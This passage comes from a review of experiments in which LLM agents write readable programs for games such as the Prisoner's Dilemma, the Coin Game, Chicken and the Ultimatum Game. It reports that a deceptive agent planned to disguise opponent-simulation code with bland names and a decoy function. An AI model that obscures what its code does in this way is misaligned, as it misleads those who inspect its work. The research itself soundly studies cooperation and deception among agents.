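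All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolving populations, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid, selfish agents scored best and took over the population.

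The agents made surprisingly little use of readable code during play. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of moves. The agents still responded to the code they read between matches. GPT-4o classified the programs and judged only 9.9% of them unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

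Access to code also doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand it. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to simulate its opponent's next move while making its program look like a simple rule for chasing coins. It planned to include a decoy function and to hide the simulation behind bland names, but the finished program had only the bland names.

In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The agents wrote their programs without coordinating, and the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After mutual cooperation, they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases. Two separately written programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would almost certainly have defected throughout. However, the instructions asked for programs that cooperate with similar ones and suggested opening with cooperation,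 so the test shows that models can write such programs, but not that self-interested models would choose to.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025) had o4-mini write a program in reply to the opponent's code, test it and revise it, with the two sides taking turns. In three small coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder game, where two agents had to meet to collect food, results varied widely from one revision to the next.

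### Unequal demands

Most of these experiments test whether agents cooperate or defect, not how they divide the gains. In the December 2025 matrix games, both players always receive the same payoff, so there is nothing to divide. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, each program either cooperates or defects. With readable code, every equilibrium they found gives both players the same payoff.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents could have written extortionate programs, but the classification counted any attempt to profit from a weakness as exploitation, without distinguishing a demand for a larger share from simple defection. The agents also rewrote their programs after every match, so an opponent who read a harsh demand had reason to hope the next program would drop it.

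In Hutter's experiments with Chicken, where each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, transparent agents used LOLA and SOS to try to make each other swerve. This could work for one agent, but when both tried it, both could end up going straight, the worst result for each. The same methods had reliably produced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players don't have to settle who gives way.

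Hutter also examined a small Ultimatum Game in which the agents could not predict each other's moves. The proposer offers either $5 each, which the responder always accepts, or $8 for herself and $2 for him. A responder who ignores the proposer's learning always becomes more willing to accept $2. A LOLA responder sometimes becomes less willing, because the proposer earns more from fair offers if he accepts unfair ones less than five eighths of the time. An SOS responder never becomes less willing. Hutter calculated which way each player would adjust from a given starting point, so the result shows how a responder can learn to refuse an unfair offer, but not how often two such learners would reach a fair split.
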